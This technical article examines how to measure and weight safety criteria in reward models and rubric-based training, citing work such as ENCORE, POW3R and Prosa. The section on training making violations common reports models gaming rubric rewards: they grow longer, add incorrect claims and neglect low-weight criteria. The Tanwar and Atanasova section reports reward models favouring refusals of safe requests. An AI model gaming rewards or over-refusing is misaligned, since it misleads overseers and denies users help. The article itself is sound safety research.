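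OpenAI used a reward with this property in training GPT-5. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe two reward models for safety-related prompts, one for helpfulness and one for compliance with the safety policy. Each gives a score from 0 to 1, and the final reward is the product:

$$\text{reward} = \text{helpfulness} \times \text{safety}$$

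A severe violation gets a safety score of 0, so the reward is 0 however helpful the response is. Borderline violations get intermediate scores. A safe refusal can still earn a high reward if it offers useful alternatives, because the helpfulness score includes them.

With this formula, the effect of a violation depends on the reward the response would otherwise receive. A severe violation lowers the reward by 0.9 points if helpfulness is 0.9, but by only 0.2 points if it is 0.2. Even a regression that includes the interaction can be misleading, because its coefficient for violation alone is the penalty for a response with zero helpfulness, which is 0. Subtracting the average helpfulness from every helpfulness rating before fitting the regression makes this coefficient the penalty for a response of average helpfulness.

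Thresholds in severity need a similar test. The analyst writes several versions of a response, from harmless to severely harmful, and estimates a separate coefficient for each level. A sudden drop between two adjacent levels suggests a threshold. All these tests work best with raw scores. If software compresses the scores to between 0 and 1, those near 0 can differ only slightly, and an ordinary penalty can look like a veto.

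### When the reward model really is insensitive

The direct test may also find almost no penalty for violations. In that case, the low importance score was correct. The reward model may have learned little about the criterion because violations were rare in its training data, so the criterion seldom distinguished one response from another.

The mathematics is simplest for a reward model that is a weighted sum of ratings. For training pair $i$, let $x_{ik}$ be the chosen response's rating on criterion $k$ minus the rejected response's rating, and let $w_k$ be the criterion's weight. The Bradley–Terry formula gives the actual choice a probability of

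$$p_i=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\sum_k w_k x_{ik}}}$$

Training minimises the average of $-\ln p_i$ over $N$ pairs. The derivative of $-\ln p_i$ with respect to the chosen response's lead is $-(1-p_i)$, and the derivative of the lead with respect to $w_k$ is $x_{ik}$. Multiplying the two and averaging gives the gradient, which determines how training changes the weight:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_k}=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(1-p_i)\,x_{ik}$$

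When both responses in a pair have the same safety rating, $x_{ik}=0$, so the pair contributes nothing to the gradient for the safety weight. In the other pairs, $1-p_i$ lies between 0 and 1, so a yes-or-no violation contributes at most 1 to the sum. Whether the violation was an insult or a recipe for poison makes no difference unless the ratings record severity.

Suppose people chose a response from each of the 10,000 pairs in the worked example as the Bradley–Terry formula predicts. A new reward model begins training on those choices with all its weights at zero, so every $p_i$ is 0.5. The safer response won about 90 of the 100 differing pairs, so the gradient for the violation weight has magnitude 0.5 × (90 − 10) / 10,000 = 0.004. The gradient for the helpfulness weight is about 0.22, more than 50 times as large.

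If each training step changed every weight by exactly its gradient, the helpfulness weight would be almost final after 100 steps, but the violation penalty would have reached only about 0.4 points of its final 2.7. (The final value isn't quite 3 because the model has no ratings for whatever produces the noise.) The penalty would take about 2,100 steps to reach 90% of its final value. Real training methods often enlarge small steps, which shortens the delay, but a developer who stops training early can still get a reward model that penalises violations too lightly.

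The size of each contribution matters as well as the number. *When Distance Distracts* (Xie, Bai et al., 2025) analyses the gradient for real reward models, which calculate a score from a list of numbers that represents the response. For the final layer, its size is exactly $1-p_i$ times the distance between the two responses' lists. Two nearly identical responses therefore produce a weak update even when the model ranks them wrongly.

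In RewardBench, a public collection of response pairs for testing reward models, the two responses in a safety pair were typically much farther apart than those in a reasoning pair. This should help reward models learn the difference between refusing and complying. But Xie and colleagues attribute weak updates to small distances, not to subject matter, so two medical answers that differ only in one dangerous dosage could produce updates as weak as two computer programs that differ only in one wrong line. They gave closer pairs more weight in training, which improved accuracy on the reasoning category by over 5%.

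The direct test separates these problems from a sampling artefact:

| Penalty in the direct test | Human choices when responses differ on safety | Likely explanation of a low importance score |
|---|---|---|
| Large | Mostly the safer response | Violations rarely varied in the analyst's sample |
| Near zero | Mostly the safer response | The reward model learned the preference poorly |
| Near zero | Evenly split | The choices contain no overall preference for safety |
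| Negative (violations raise the score) | Mostly the unsafe response | The reward model learned a preference for violations |

The last row is a real possibility, as with the reward model trained on LMArena choices that scored 8.9% on safety questions.

### When helpfulness and harmlessness compete

The derivation assumes a separate weight for each criterion. In a neural network, the criteria share parameters, so training on a pair that differs only in helpfulness can still change how the network scores harm. Tanwar and Atanasova (2026) studied this in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* by training 54 small reward models on HH-RLHF. A third of the models learned from the helpfulness comparisons, a third from the harmlessness ones, and a third from both. The next table gives their average accuracy on pairs where guessing would score 50%.

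| Test | Harmlessness data only | Helpfulness data only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse dangerous requests | 95.8% | 0.2% | 41.6% |
| Refuse offensive requests | 99.0% | 18.7% | 87.0% |
| Refuse unsafe requests (XSTest) | 98.7% | 11.5% | 86.1% |
| Answer safe requests that sound unsafe (XSTest) | 5.8% | 91.4% | 63.9% |

For dangerous requests, the models trained on both kinds of data preferred the wrong response more often than the right one. A shortage of violations in the test sample can't explain this, since one response was safer in every pair. The same architectures scored 95.8% after training on harmlessness data alone, so they could learn the distinction. Harmlessness comparisons make up a whole subset of HH-RLHF, which suggests that competition between the two goals contributed more to this failure than rarity did.

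The last row shows that the models trained on harmlessness data do very well on requests they should refuse, but they also favoured refusals when the request was safe. An analyst whose direct test used only dangerous prompts would wrongly conclude that the models penalise harm specifically, when they favour refusals in general.

To find the neurons responsible, Tanwar and Atanasova then selected the 10% with the strongest average activity on each kind of data. The sets for helpfulness and harmlessness overlapped by about 50%, compared with 30% for random selections. Switching off the shared neurons in the models trained on both kinds of data lowered accuracy by 10 points on harmlessness tests and 4.4 points on helpfulness tests. Switching off the neurons that belonged only to the harmlessness set lowered harmlessness accuracy by 1.2 points.

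They also replaced the shared neurons' activity with values from the single-goal models. Values from the helpful model and the harmless model tended to move accuracy on harmlessness tests in opposite directions. The study covers only small models from the GPT-2 and SmolLM2 families. The competition may be weaker in large reward models with more capacity to represent the two goals separately.

### Does the model recognise harm without penalising it?

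A reward model may fail to penalise a harmful response because it can't recognise the harm, or because it recognises the harm but gives it no weight. Huo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Preference Representations*, tested recognition separately. For their benchmark, MRMBench, they left the reward model unchanged and trained a small classifier to detect harmful responses from the internal state that the model uses to calculate its score. They also balanced the labels, so the result doesn't depend on how rare harm is in ordinary use.

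In the easier version of the test, accuracy on harmlessness ranged from 54.5% for UltraRM-13B to 90.9% for GPM-LLaMA-3.1-8B. A baseline built on Llama-2-13B-Chat, which is the same size as UltraRM, reached 78.1%. RM-Gemma-2B, a reward model from another developer, also scored exactly 54.5%, so the simple classifier probably gave every response the more common label for both models and found no usable information about harm in either.

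High accuracy is harder to interpret, since the final score may not depend on the information that the classifier finds. Huo and colleagues report that accuracy correlated above 0.8 with the quality of chatbots trained on the reward models, for harmlessness and the other criteria. But they used only ten reward models, which differed mainly in the amount of training data, and more data could have improved accuracy and chatbot quality independently. A matched-pair test on the same reward models would show whether they give lower scores to responses containing harm that the classifier can detect.

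*Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) presents SARM, a reward model design that uses a sparse autoencoder to break the model's internal state into features. The reward is the sum of each feature's activity times its weight, so the weights can be read directly. A feature for harmful actions and advice has a weight of −0.000877, and one for calculations and programming has a weight of +0.000801. Per unit of activity, the two change the reward by about the same amount, but if the harmful-advice feature were seldom active, it would explain far less of the variance in scores.

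Zhang and colleagues also found the feature most closely associated with safe responses, multiplied its weight by a constant, and scored the responses in RewardBench 2 again. Scores for the preferred responses to safety prompts rose clearly, while the distribution of all other scores hardly changed, as one would expect if the feature matters a great deal in a small part of the data. The experiment shows that the feature can control the reward, but it doesn't measure how much the original model penalised a violation.

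### Scores for features and parts of the network

Other methods rank the internal parts of a reward model, and they can undervalue rare violations too. Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, looked for safety features in a reward model trained on about 102,000 pairs from two safety datasets. They added up each feature's activity over all chosen responses ($h^+$) and all rejected responses ($h^-$), and gave it the score

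$$s=\frac{h^+-h^-}{h^++h^-+C}$$

where $C$ is the average of $h^++h^-$ over all features. GPT-4o then rated how relevant the top-ranked features were to safety, from 1 to 5, and the researchers kept the 32 with a rating of 5. In a check on 500 random features, GPT-4o and human annotators gave the same rating over 80% of the time and never differed by more than 2.

Dividing by the feature's own activity partly corrects for rarity, but $C$ limits the correction. A feature that appears only in rejected responses scores −0.5 if its total activity is average, and about −0.01 if its total activity is a hundredth of the average. A rare kind of violation would therefore rank low even if people rejected it every time. Using safety datasets reduces this problem by making violations in general common, but it doesn't help with kinds of violation that are rare within those datasets.

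The top feature of 16,384 had a score of 0.59, and GPT-4o described it as content that promotes harmful, explicit or discriminatory themes. The formula gives a positive score to features that were more active in the responses people preferred. This feature may respond to the topic of harm, which a good refusal also mentions, rather than to harm itself. Even a plausible label doesn't show how the reward changes when a response commits the violation, so that still needs to be tested.

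*reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) compared the observational and causal methods on two reward models. The observational method divides the final score among 64 parts of the network by how much each adds. The causal method replaces one part's activity on the preferred response with its activity on the rejected response and measures how much the score changes. If the methods agreed, parts with a large share of the score would also have a large effect when replaced.

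The two measures didn't agree. For the safety pair, their rank correlation was −0.07 in the first model and +0.08 in the second, both indistinguishable from zero. Averaged over three kinds of pair, the correlation was −0.26 in the first model and −0.03 in the second. For the first model's helpfulness pair, the last layers received most of the credit, but replacing the first layers changed the score most.

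Nadaf used only one pair of each kind for this comparison and ranked parts of a network rather than criteria such as safety. The large effect of replacing an early layer is also unsurprising, since every later layer depends on it. Still, in this case, an exact division of the score was a poor guide to what would change it.

### When the pairs are unlike real violations

Matched pairs have a similar weakness if the violations are artificial. A language model asked to add a violation may write something blatant, such as an openly labelled recipe for poison, while a real chatbot might give the same information in a polite answer to a chemistry question. A reward model that responds mainly to alarming words would penalise the recipe but not the polite answer.

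The analyst can check for this by also collecting real violations, from adversarial prompts or from a model without safety training, and estimating their penalty in a regression that includes the other criteria. If artificial violations lower the score by 3 points and real ones lower it by 1, the 1-point estimate better predicts how the reward model will score a chatbot's actual responses. Reber and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can objectively verify whether a rewrite changed only the intended attribute, so someone also has to read a sample of the pairs.

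Some violations can't be isolated. *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations* (2024), which edits responses along named criteria to see what changes a reward model's preference, warns that a suitable edit may not exist for every comparison. If a response consists entirely of instructions for making a weapon, removing the violation removes the answer, and a refusal in its place also differs in helpfulness, length and tone. The score difference is then the net effect of complying instead of refusing. This difference is worth reporting because a chatbot in training often has to choose between the two, but the analyst shouldn't present it as the penalty for the violation alone.

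## Using a ranking to weight, drop or report criteria

A developer may rank criteria to choose weights for a new reward model or to shorten the list of criteria, and an outside researcher may do so to describe an existing model. A variance share alone isn't enough for any of these purposes.

Variance shares would be especially bad weights for safety. In the worked example, safety's share is 0.036 and helpfulness's is 0.4625. A new reward model with those weights would penalise a violation only as much as a drop of 0.08 standard deviations in helpfulness, whereas the original model penalised it as much as a drop of 3 standard deviations. The rarer violations were in the sample, the less the new model would penalise each one.

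### Weights that favour steady ratings

Li and colleagues proposed nearly the opposite in March 2025, in a method called ENCORE. A language model rates each response from 0 to 1 on ten safety rules, such as respecting privacy and condemning violence. For each rule $k$, the researchers calculate the entropy of its ratings:

$$H_k=-\sum_z p_k(z)\ln p_k(z)$$

Here $p_k(z)$ is the share of responses with rating $z$. Entropy is 0 if every response gets the same rating, and highest if the ratings are spread evenly over the scale. The researchers measured each rule's accuracy as how often it gave the higher rating to the response that people preferred. On PKU-SafeRLHF, entropy and accuracy correlated at −0.96 across the ten rules, so rules with more concentrated ratings tended to agree more with people's preferences. On HH-RLHF, with 20 rules and a smaller rating model, the correlation was −0.89.

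ENCORE therefore lowers a rule's weight as its entropy rises:

$$w_k=\frac{e^{-H_k/2}}{\sum_j e^{-H_j/2}}$$

Calculating the weights requires no preference labels and almost no computation. On RewardBench's safety tasks, a reward model with these weights ranked 88.5% of pairs correctly, compared with 85.5% for equal weights, a gain of about 22 of 740 pairs. Seventeen of those were in one task, Do Not Answer, where accuracy rose from 79.4% to 91.9%. Li and colleagues also report a gain with a second base model, but the accuracies for all five tasks are identical to those in another experiment even though the overall averages differ, so at least one of those results contains an error.

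ENCORE gives the most weight to rules that nearly every response satisfies, whereas a variance ranking puts them last. In the worked example, ENCORE's formula would give safety 62% of the weight if helpfulness and formatting ratings were spread evenly over 11 levels and 0.5% of responses contained safety violations. Yet safety accounts for only 5% of the variation that the criteria explain.

In an appendix, Li and colleagues discuss a rule that gets the same rating on every response. They think a capable rater would rarely give such constant ratings, and that they might reflect a confident judgment that every response satisfies the rule. But ratings would also be constant if the rater couldn't recognise violations, or if every response in the sample violated the rule. In each case the entropy is 0 and the rule gets the largest possible weight. Having the rater score some deliberate violations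 would show whether it can recognise them.

A rule that gives every response the same rating has zero entropy but can't identify the preferred response, so the link between low entropy and accuracy must fail at some entropy above zero. The theoretical argument for ENCORE doesn't establish where. Li and colleagues prove that training gives almost no weight to a "maximally entropic" rule, which they define as one that doesn't rate preferred responses higher. A rule can have high entropy without meeting this definition, because its ratings can be spread evenly from 0 to 1 and still be higher for the preferred response every time.

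### Weights that follow the variation

Many developers now train chatbots on rubrics, which are lists of criteria for individual prompts. A language model marks each criterion as passed or failed, and the reward is usually the weighted share of criteria that the response passes. In a common training method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the chatbot writes several responses to the same prompt, and the algorithm compares each reward with the group's average. A criterion that every response passes raises all the rewards equally, so it doesn't affect that training step.

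In *Not Every Rubric Teaches Equally*, Tyagi, Guo and colleagues (2026) measured how often all the responses in a group get the same result on a criterion, using responses from two models to 1,300 prompts. For 17% to 26% of the criteria, every response in the group passed, and for another 20% to 33%, every response failed. About half of the criteria with the highest human-assigned weights had the same result for every response.

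Their method, POW3R, shifts weight towards criteria that currently separate the responses. It multiplies each weight by a factor between 0.67 and 1.5, so a criterion that doesn't currently separate them keeps much of its weight in case failures appear later. POW3R had the best result in 24 of 30 comparisons, and in one analysis it reached the same scores as simpler rewards in 2.5 to 4 times fewer training steps. The researchers still use the original human weights to evaluate the finished model. A developer can therefore use variation to guide training without treating it as a measure of importance.

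*OCRia-1 Technical Report* (2026) describes a harsher rule that cuts the weight of a part of the reward by up to 70% when that part stops varying. The developers can exempt a part that stopped varying because the model is stuck on it. A safety criterion would need an exemption for the opposite reason, that the model nearly always satisfies it.

Other methods increase the weight of rare failures. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (Shen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) uses "whitened" weights, which prevent correlated criteria from counting several times. When criteria are uncorrelated, whitening divides each one by its standard deviation. The next table compares the weight of a yes-or-no safety criterion that 99.5% of responses pass with that of an otherwise similar criterion that half pass.

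| Method | Relative weight of the safety criterion |
|---|---|
| Variance used as the weight | 0.02 |
| *OCRia-1 Technical Report* | As low as 0.3 |
| POW3R, when no response in the group fails | About 0.45 |
| Equal weights | 1 |
| ENCORE | 1.4 |
| Whitened weights | 7 |

The weights differ by a factor of about 350, and none of these formulas includes how much harm a violation does. The whitened weight is also undefined if no response in the sample fails, because the formula would divide by zero.

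In *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, Xia, Xu and Shi (2026) instead divide by the spread within each group of responses. They sorted rubric criteria into dimensions, including factual reliability, communication style and safety. During training, the total reward rose, but factual reliability and communication style each fell in the part that the other dimensions couldn't predict. They don't report such a fall for safety. Dimensions with many heavily weighted criteria had dominated the total, so the researchers standardised each dimension within the group and then averaged them with equal weight. This raised the average score late in training from 67.4 to 72.5 on Arena-Hard, a chatbot benchmark. Averaging without standardising lowered it to 64.8.

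Standardising penalises rare violations heavily. If one of eight responses fails the only safety criterion, its safety score is 2.65 standard deviations below the group's average. If half the group fails, each failing response is only 1 standard deviation below. But standardising ignores how serious a violation is, so a rude remark and a recipe for poison would both score −2.65 if each were the only failure in a group of eight.

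### Would a safety criterion survive filtering?

Removing a criterion is riskier than giving it a low weight, because a removed criterion can't affect the score when a response violates it. The choice of filter determines whether a safety criterion that nearly every response passes would be kept.

The filtering in *Prosa* (Malaquias Junior, Bonás and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 1,000 real conversations in Brazilian Portuguese, would often remove a rarely triggered safety criterion. GPT-5.2 wrote 12,920 criteria for judging the answers, and the researchers removed 34.9% of them. One filter removes every criterion that all 16 tested models pass. If each model's answer had an independent 0.5% chance of violating a safety criterion, all 16 would pass it 92% of the time, and the filter would then remove it.

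Dropping a criterion that all 16 models pass is reasonable for ranking those models, because it can't change their order. But the researchers froze the filtered list so that others could use it to test new models. If a new model commits a violation that the original 16 avoided, it loses no points. The researchers also suggest that the same criteria might work as a training reward, where the missing criteria could matter more.

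Another of their filters can remove a safety criterion that does vary. It deletes any criterion that the two highest-scoring models fail and the lowest-scoring one passes, on the assumption that the criterion is backwards. If two capable models answered a dangerous request and a weak one refused it, the filter would delete the criterion that favours the refusal.

The method of Shen and colleagues is more likely to keep a rarely triggered criterion. It starts with eight sample responses, and if more than two of them pass a criterion, a language model splits it into narrower ones. The published algorithm also keeps the original criterion unless it overlaps or conflicts with another. A safety criterion that all eight responses pass would therefore probably remain in some form.

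Shen and colleagues' second filter is more dangerous for safety because it discards criteria that favour responses from Llama3-8B over those from the stronger GPT-4o. They warn that the filter can fail where people prefer caution or certain refusals. In such domains, they recommend turning it off or replacing it with a check that either uses several strong models or exempts the affected criteria.

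### What pruning gains

One good reason to shorten a list of criteria is that bad criteria can make judgments worse. Shen and colleagues had GPT-4o choose the better of two responses. It was right 55.6% of the time without criteria, but only 42.9% of the time with criteria that a language model had written from the prompt alone. With their full method, which adds and reweights criteria as well as filtering them, accuracy was 73.3%.

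Some of the apparent gains from pruning come from dividing by fewer criteria. In *Prosa*, filtering widened the average gap between neighbouring models by 47%. A model's score is the percentage of criteria it passes, so removing 34.9% of the criteria would widen every gap by 54% even if those criteria had never separated two models. The wider gaps are therefore not evidence that the remaining criteria measure quality better.

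Reducing computation is a stronger reason to drop criteria. Tyagi and colleagues ask a language model about each criterion separately for each of 16 responses. Their image-based prompts have 8.4 criteria on average, so each prompt needs about 134 judgments, and removing one criterion saves 16. Redundancy is another good reason to shorten a list, but an analyst can merge overlapping safety criteria instead of dropping them, without losing coverage.

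*Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) raises a different problem, which is that when every response passes every criterion, the rewards are all equal and provide no training signal. Rubrics do go stale like this, but deleting the criteria that every response passes doesn't help. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward and divides by its standard deviation, so if the reward is a simple weighted sum, deleting a criterion on which all responses score the same doesn't change the normalized rewards. Restoring the signal requires new criteria that separate the responses, and a developer can add those while keeping the old safety criterion.

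### Training can make violations common

A criterion that was inactive in an audit may become active once training begins. Suppose that a violation in the worked example adds 1 point to the reward for apparent helpfulness, perhaps because the response answers a question that a safe response would decline. With the 3-point penalty, a violation lowers the reward by 2 points overall. If the developer drops the safety criterion, a violation raises the reward by 1 point.

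In the ideal solution described earlier, training multiplies the odds of a violation by $e^{\Delta r/\beta}$, where $\Delta r$ is the net change in reward. A smaller $\beta$ lets the chatbot move further from its original behaviour. Before training, 0.5% of the chatbot's responses contain violations.

| $\beta$ | Violation rate with the safety criterion | Violation rate without it |
|---|---|---|
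| 1 | 0.07% | 1.3% |
| 0.5 | 0.009% | 3.6% |
| 0.25 | 0.0002% | 22% |

At a violation rate of 22%, about 34% of random response pairs would differ on safety, up from 1% in the audit. If the analyst repeated the dominance analysis on those responses with the original reward model, safety would rank first, because dropping the criterion for its low rank would have made violations more common.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei et al., 2026) provides some evidence that training neglects criteria with little weight. In the medical and science rubrics studied, 90.2% of the weight rewarded a response for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and 8.6% was for avoiding something undesirable or being correct. Training raised the pass rate on the first kind of criterion from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the pass rate on the second kind fell from 51.6%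 to 49.6%.

The trained model's answers also became longer and contained more incorrect claims. In one medical run, judges who used the rubric preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts, but judges without it preferred the original model on 78.4%. The drop of 2 percentage points is small, though. The neglected criteria were also triggered often, since the original model already failed about half of them.

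Shen and colleagues report a larger change in safety. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on ordinary rubrics written by a language model, then tested it on BiGGen Bench, which covers a range of chatbot abilities. Its safety score fell from 70.1 to 61.0, while its overall score barely changed (67.0 to 66.9). With their own method, the safety score was 70.9. They don't report how often safety criteria varied during training, so the drop could have another cause, such as missing or badly written safety criteria.

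### Separate safety models and vetoes

A developer can avoid many of these problems by taking safety out of the weighted sum. Meta did this for Llama 2, a family of language models released in 2023, by training one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety. The reward was the safety score if the prompt was likely to elicit an unsafe answer or the response fell below a safety threshold, and the helpfulness score otherwise. The rarity of violations in ordinary conversations therefore didn't reduce the safety score's influence when one occurred.

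Later methods combine the scores differently. For GPT-5, for example, OpenAI multiplied them. *CARE* (2026) applies the same idea to constraints against gaming the reward, so failing a single constraint makes the whole reward zero. *RUBAS* (2026), a method for training safer AI agents, is milder because failing a strict criterion gives one dimension a penalty score, but that dimension is still part of a weighted average.

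*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) explains that an ordinary deduction may not be enough because a chatbot can offset it by adding content that earns credit. The method's "failure clauses" instead cancel all credit for a dimension if the response does something specific, such as delaying urgent care. Credit from other dimensions can still make up for the loss.

A veto affects the scores only when a violation appears, but then it takes full effect, so its share of the variance in an audit is irrelevant to whether it should be kept. It needs accurate labels because, when violations are rare, false flags can easily outnumber real ones, and the chatbot may then learn to avoid whatever confused the rater.

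Vetoes can also remove the training signal on difficult prompts. If 90% of responses to an adversarial prompt contain a violation, all eight responses in a group will contain one 43% of the time. Every reward in such a group is zero, so the chatbot learns nothing from it. A graded safety score would still distinguish a mild violation from a severe one. A reasonable compromise is to use graded penalties for most violations and keep the veto for the few kinds that no amount of helpfulness could justify.

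### A filled-in report for the worked example

An analyst who only wants to describe a reward model can report more than one measure of importance. The safety entry for the worked example could look like this, with an invented result for the direct test.

| Item | Result for the safety criterion |
|---|---|
| Sample | 10,000 pairs of responses from the current chatbot to ordinary prompts |
| Violations in each pair | Neither response 9,900, only A 50, only B 50, both 0 |
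| Differing share | 1.0% (95% interval 0.8% to 1.2%) |
| Effect per violation | −3.0 points (−3.2 to −2.8) |
| Variance share | 3.6% of all variation in reward, third of three criteria |
| Human choices in differing pairs | The safer response won 90 of 100 (82% to 95%) |
| Pseudo-R² for human choices | 0.005, with a ceiling of 0.010 |
| Direct test | −3.0 points (−3.3 to −2.7) in 25 matched pairs |
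| Projected variance share on adversarial prompts | 48%, if 25% of pairs differ and the penalty stays the same |

If there is room for only one sentence, it could include the information needed to interpret each number: "A violation lowers the reward by about 3 points, but only 1% of pairs differed on safety, so violations account for 3.6% of the variation in reward in this sample."

The same template works when there is little data. For the earlier audit, which had only 4 differing pairs, the ceiling would be 0.0004 and the rank would stay blank. If nobody has run the direct test, the entry should include that fact.

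A developer who uses the reward model for training should repeat the counts with responses from each saved version of the chatbot. With 500 pairs per version, if the share of differing pairs rose from 1% to 5%, the count would rise from about 5 to about 25. The developer should keep checking for the violation even after removing its criterion from the reward, since otherwise nobody would notice a rise.
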